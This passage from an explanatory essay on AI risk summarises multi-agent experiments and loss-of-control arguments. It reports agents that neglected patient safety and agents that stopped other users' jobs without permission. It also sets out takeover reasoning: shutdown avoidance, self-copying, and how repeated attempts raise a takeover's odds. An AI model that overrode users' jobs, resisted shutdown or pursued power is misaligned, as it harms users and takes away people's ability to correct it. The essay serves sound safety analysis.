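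Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's safety advantage over the team shrank from 24 percentage points to 4. This statistical association does not prove the cause, and the pattern was much weaker for the news recommender.

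Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole project and have the project manager write a safety document for everyone. All the models came from one company, so other companies' models may respond differently.

In those teams everyone worked on the same project. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, instead studied agents that served different people and had to share something scarce. They compared teams where each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that acted for all the users. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

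| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team that can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Time to test and merge code before a release | Value of merged work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The figures are for Claude Opus 5. In the fourth setting, where assistants arranged group meals and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

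Many agents in the large teams did nothing. When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the percentage of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The total result was often better when this happened, though probably not for the users whose jobs were stopped.

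Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies. A team leader helped with the computing budget. In the clinic, three clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the coordinator. The teams could already do the work, but many agents had offered urgent patients a later date instead of moving a routine appointment.

The harm in both studies was modest and simulated. Similar teams running power grids or hospitals across a country could cause catastrophic harm, but that is an extrapolation. Giving one agent authority over the group makes neglect less likely, but it also makes the group more like a single system, so a leader with bad goals could do more damage than any other member.

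The experiments used general-purpose models, but their breadth did not cause the failures. Narrow systems can also produce tacit price-fixing, gaps in accountability, and crashes caused by interacting programs. Face-recognition software can enable mass surveillance, and recommendation systems can spread frightening and divisive posts because people click on them. Preventing AI developers from building a superintelligence would not solve any of these problems.

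### Why losing control depends on breadth

Loss of control, in the most serious sense, means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down, and have no way to regain that power. People who argue that this could happen usually assume that one system, or a closely coordinated group of systems, has several abilities at once.

An AI agent might have goals that give it a reason to avoid being shut down. If it excels only at hacking, it may copy itself to other computers, but it still has to pay for electricity, avoid attention and get broken hardware repaired. An agent that excels only at persuasion can recruit helpers but depends on their skills and loyalty. One that can plan, persuade and develop technology can use each ability to support the others. If an agent lacks a necessary ability and nobody supplies it, people can exploit that weakness.

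The ability to recover from setbacks may matter most. A plan with four necessary parts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, has about a 6 per cent chance of working if the system gets one attempt at each part. If the system can learn enough from its failures to make five independent attempts at each part, the chance rises to about 88 per cent. This assumes that nobody stops the system after a failed attempt, so early detection could matter as much as any limit on what the system can do.

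However, to take control, a system needs breadth only across the abilities that bring and keep power, not superiority in "virtually all domains". Human dictators have seized countries without being the best doctors, composers or engineers in them. A system that excelled at Bostrom's six superpowers and failed at poetry, childcare and tennis might not qualify as a superintelligence, but it would be just as hard to stop.

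#### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction. In outline, it has four steps:

1. AI will acquire whatever allows humans, but not chimpanzees, to build rockets and cities, and will then surpass humans.
2. Powerful AI systems will probably have goals of their own and pursue them stubbornly, because stubborn pursuit of goals is useful for many tasks.
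3. Developers train AI models instead of designing them piece by piece, and cannot reliably give them the goals they intend.
4. A superintelligence with other goals would have uses for the resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it.

The fourth step requires breadth. A superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, would leave people no area of strength in which to defend themselves. But on the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, they call superintelligence "plausibly overkill". The AI in the book's takeover story starts only slightly smarter than humans. It would still need many abilities, but its speed and large number of copies could make up for having only a small lead in each.

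Generality contributes nothing to the third step. A system that surpassed people at everything would not threaten their control if it reliably accepted correction, so generality makes a takeover possible without making it likely.

#### The critics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", dispute the first and fourth steps. They distinguish ability from power and argue that people can decide how much power to give AI systems. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people with good tools at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, even a system that is superhuman in science would lack two abilities that a takeover seems to need. This is a prediction about particular domains, so evidence could overturn it. AI has already passed several limits that people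 expected to last.

Other critics concentrate on goals. The philosopher William MacAskill objects to the comparison between AI training and evolution, which gave humans goals that often conflict with reproduction. Unlike evolution, developers can watch how a model behaves in many situations, including artificial ones, and retrain it. MacAskill adds that an imperfectly trained system need not have catastrophic goals. This is a good reply to the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but a weaker one to the claim that the risk is serious, because a system that could plan and deceive might behave well whenever it was likely being watched.

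In Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, humanity faces a single AI opponent. Drexler's collection of AI services would include no such opponent unless someone combined the services into one agent with goals.

People could also lose control without any takeover, through what Jan Kulveit and colleagues called "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Governments and companies now have to take some account of ordinary people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did all those jobs better and more cheaply, institutions could stop depending on people and slowly stop serving them. No single system would need to be a superintelligence or have hostile goals. But AI systems together would need to do a very wide range of work, because people would keep some influence as long as important work still required them.

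### The risks compared

In the table, "observed" means the effect has occurred in the world or in an experiment. "Argued" means there is a developed argument and some evidence for its premises. "Speculative" means the risk depends on several steps that nobody has seen.

| System | Risk | Does it require breadth? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | Suggests dangerous molecules to people | No | Observed in 2022, as predictions only |
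| Narrow tool | Enables a mass-casualty attack | No, but people must have the other skills | Argued |
| Interacting narrow programs | Sudden market crash | No | Observed in 2010 |
| Savant in AI research | Faster AI development | Only within AI research | Observed, though its size is uncertain |
| Savant in AI research | Intelligence explosion | Not at first | Argued |
| Savant in another powerful field | Acquires the other superpowers on its own | Some, to find and fill its gaps | Speculative |
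| Team of AI agents | Neglects safety or wastes shared resources | No | Observed in simulated tasks |
| Connected services with many owners | Harmful megasystem that nobody can control | Across the network, for the worst cases | Speculative |
| AI throughout the economy | Gradual loss of human influence | Yes, across AI as a whole | Argued |
| Domain-general superintelligence | Permanent loss of human control | Yes, across the abilities that bring power | Argued, and strongly disputed |
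| AI slightly above human level | Takeover followed by human extinction | Yes, but with smaller leads | Speculative |
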